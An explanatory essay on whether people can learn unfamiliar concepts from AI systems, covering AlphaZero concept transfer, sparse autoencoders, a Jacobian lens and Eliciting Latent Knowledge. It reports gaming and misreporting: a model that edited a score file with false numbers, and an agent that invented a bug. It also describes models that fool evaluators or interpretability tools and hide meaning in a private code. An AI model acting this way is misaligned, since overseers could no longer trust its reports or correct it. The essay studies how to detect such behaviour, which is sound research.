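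Some evidence suggests that different minds arrive at similar concepts. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its activations. A method that used no labels also found several factors that people could interpret. Perhaps anything that plays chess well has to keep track of whether its king is safe, and anything that predicts people well has to represent flattery. But we can't tell how many unfamiliar concepts a model has by finding familiar ones in it.

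People may lack a concept because they haven't learned it or because they couldn't grasp it however well someone taught it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises concerns about the more extreme case, in which a system's ways of thinking are incommensurable with ours. The link between judges' decisions and grooming was an easy case, because people named it in ordinary words once they saw the right pairs of faces.

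### Features without labels

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody has named. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. If h is the activations, f_i is the strength of feature i (never negative) and d_i is that feature's direction, with length 1, training makes

|h − Σ f_i d_i|² + λ Σ f_i

as small as possible. The first part penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations badly, and the second for using more or stronger features than it needs. Researchers usually allow many more features than the layer has activations.

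Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a passage produces (3, 4). The autoencoder could represent this exactly as 3 units of a feature along (1, 0) and 4 units of a feature along (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ. It could also use 5 units of a single feature along (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. If many passages produce activations along this direction, training will tend to give the direction its own feature, whether or not anyone has a word for what the passages share.

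Working out what each feature means is a further step, in which people look at the examples that activate it most or a model writes a description (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Both methods can go wrong. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 passages, and a researcher reads the 20 that activate it most, sees that they are all apologies, and labels it "apology". The label fits those 20 passages, but the feature actually responds whenever a writer admits a small fault before asking for something, and apologies are only the most extreme cases. A language model could read all 10,000 passages, but it would have to describe the feature in words that people know, and if none fitted it would probably choose the nearest.

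### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Olah also hoped that people could use a trained model as a "microscope", learning about the world by examining what the model had learned instead of letting it act. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did something like this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

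They first looked for positions that involved advanced ideas by comparing two versions of AlphaZero and keeping the positions where the two chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected. If z⁺ is the activations at some point in the preferred continuation and z⁻ is those at the same point in a rejected one, they looked for a direction v such that

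v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every point. From the directions that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers a plan because the plan has more of some quality, and v is the direction of that quality. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. The calculation used no human labels.

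Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether each concept was teachable. They found other positions that fitted the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's own positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

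The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. In a late layer of the network, activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those for the same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it better from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from an equal number of directions in human games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. This test measures novelty only indirectly, since players might understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

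Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
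| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If the concepts are independent, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the reported error suggests, though it probably isn't just chance. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. They could have tested this by having other players study unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network, but there are few players this strong to recruit.

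In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but Black's king was now weaker, which later made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them.

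The method doesn't produce a written description of a concept. Schut and colleagues described this one themselves, roughly as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they warn that their description may miss much of the concept's depth. They add that any description will resemble existing concepts, because its words already have meanings. If the grandmasters learned the concept, they learned it from examples, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style without being able to define it.

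The lessons didn't always work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study, describes a concept that favours gaining space over winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. An evaluator might similarly recognise a manipulative pattern and still approve the answer.

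### When the concept is about the learner

In chess, researchers can check independently whether a concept is useful, because AlphaZero's moves win games. They can test a supposed pattern in human judgement by whether it predicts people's judgements, although there is no equivalent of winning. For example, an evaluator could study examples and then try to predict which of two wordings other evaluators would approve. Participants in the study of judges did a similar task when they guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail.

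Evaluators who learn to predict other people's reactions may still react the same way themselves. People who know that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still see one as longer. Evaluators also couldn't tell by introspection whether they had become harder to influence, because people are poor at reporting what influences them. Researchers would have to give the evaluators new answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they approved.

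Teaching people a concept about their own psychology can also change the behaviour it describes, whereas teaching a grandmaster the idea behind a chess move doesn't change which move is best. An evaluator who learns that they are less careful with answers that concede a point early may start checking those answers more closely, or may become so suspicious that they reject sound ones. The explanation would then no longer predict that evaluator's behaviour, even if it had been right. Researchers would therefore need to test the explanation on people who hadn't heard it, and test separately whether hearing it helps.

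Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could serve as a framework for other systems, though they didn't try this. With a language model, researchers might look for directions that separate approved answers from rejected answers that state the same facts. But human approval is much noisier than AlphaZero's preferences. Suppose a wording raises approval of wrong answers from 10% to 11%, and researchers compare pairs of answers with and without it. When evaluators approve only one answer in a pair, the approved answer will have the wording just 53% of the time. A method that required the direction to be stronger in every approved answer than in the rejected one would fail on almost half of these pairs. Researchers would have to compare the direction's average strength in approved and rejected answers, which would take far more data.

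### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach and looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations h would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates their typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own last step converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This method is called a Jacobian lens. Because J is an average, the lens picks out words the model is in a position to use at some point, even if it isn't about to use them.

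For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had therefore used "spider" to work out its answer.

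The lens can put only a small part of the activations into words. The researchers never found this part to account for more than 10% of the variation, but it is unusually important for reasoning. In 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, they split the model's representation of that step into the part the lens could express and the rest. Swapping the expressible part for that of another concept changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so 28% of the time. This fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from entering the expressible part in later layers.

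The remainder includes much that the model does without needing to name it. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same length and broke its own lines in about the right place. Numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that required the line length, although Claude must have been using that information all along.

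A model may choose words that win approval in the way it breaks lines rather than the way it names an author, since training on ratings never requires it to work out why a wording succeeds. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the part of the activations that the lens can read. They found that the features outside that part mostly handled syntax and other low-level processing, which is mildly reassuring if they interpreted those features correctly. The basic lens also produces only a list of single tokens, so for a concept that has no word, it could at best show several related tokens.

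The lens is more promising when a model has to plan its deception. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. A developer could use the lens to look for deliberate schemes like this, but might still miss a habit of phrasing that the model had learned from thousands of ratings.

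### An explanation is also a message

Even if a model's concepts were all familiar, people would have to trust its reports about them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analyse this problem by imagining an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look fine, but the AI's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

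The owners could train a second network, called a reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But they can train it only on questions they think they can answer. A reporter that translated the AI's knowledge into plain language would do well on these, but so would a "human simulator", which answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two would give different answers only when people are mistaken, which is when the owners need the reporter.

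Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If the video fooled people on 2% of the training questions, an honest reporter will match 98% of their answers and a perfect human simulator will match all of them. Unfamiliar concepts increase the simulator's advantage. If the AI represents the vault in terms of diamonds and doors, a reporter may learn to translate fairly easily. If the AI uses concepts that people do not have, translation becomes more complicated, but simulating a person gets no harder.

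Christiano and his co-authors considered several remedies, such as favouring simpler or faster reporters, and found a way each might fail. They were looking for any plausible failure, so they didn't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

Questions about influence are especially hard for a reporter. The evaluator in the medicine case would sincerely deny that the wording had affected the approval, and a human simulator would deny it too. Collecting more explanations from evaluators wouldn't help, because in cases like this they would keep giving the same wrong answer.

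The same problem arises whenever people reward explanations for seeming good. Hubinger quotes a warning by Olah and colleagues that a model trained with feedback from an interpretability tool might learn to fool its developers, because they would be training it to look the way they want in that tool.

People already find some explanations convincing that have little to do with how a model works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) examined methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that a classifier supposedly relied on. With some methods, replacing the classifier's learned weights with random ones barely changed the highlighting, which still looked sensible because it followed the edges of objects. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. These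 studies show that a person's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, though neither asked people to choose between a faithful explanation and a more convincing one.

### Checks that don't require approval

Researchers can test an explanation by changing what it describes. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues strengthened directions for known chess themes in AlphaZero's activations, and the program then solved more puzzles on those themes. But those themes already had names, so the result supports their method in general more than any of the new concepts.

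Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar check after training Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with relevant ethical principles when asked to reflect partway through a task. They tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" became more prominent in the lens.

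When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose again to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model's at 0.25. The trained model had therefore been using whatever those directions represented. On another test of deception, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement.

Such an experiment still doesn't show that a direction's name is right, since one labelled "honest" might represent caution. To test the name, researchers can check whether it helps people predict what the model does with new inputs. Suppose the explanation is that a model opens with a concession when it expects a sceptical reader. One group reads this explanation, and another reads a false one that is equally persuasive. Both groups then predict which of two openings the model will choose for new readers. Researchers compare the groups' accuracy, regardless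 of which explanation people liked better. If the true explanation raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, about 150 predictions from each group would normally be enough to detect the difference.

The new inputs have to include cases where the explanations disagree. A human simulator will pass any test in which people's beliefs are correct, so researchers need some cases where they know people would be wrong. Olah's team had a method for creating cases with known answers, which Hubinger calls the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another tries to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. A persuasive but false account of the network would fail because the first researcher knows what was changed. However, that researcher can plant only a pattern that someone has thought of.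 A program that chose odd combinations of features at random could better imitate a concept without a name.

Other checks do not involve people. The AlphaZero study tested concepts on a student network, whose moves a useless concept would not have improved, however well it was explained. Another approach, which Gurnee and colleagues mention, is to train one part of a system to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from those words alone. A description scores well if the reconstruction is accurate, whatever people think of it. But the two parts might come to use words as a private code, in which "harbour", for instance, stood for a reader who is about to give in. The description would then still produce an accurate reconstruction but would mislead people, so researchers would still need to check that its words had their ordinary meanings.

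Developers may be able to act on a feature before anyone understands it. They could have a model answer the same questions with and without the feature's direction in its activations, then give both sets of answers to evaluators who don't know which is which. If evaluators approved fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones with the direction removed, the developers would have a good reason to leave it out. They would need questions whose answers they could verify without the evaluators, and the improvement might not extend to subjects where nobody can verify the answers. Evaluators might instead approve fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, because the feature made true explanations clearer and false ones more convincing.
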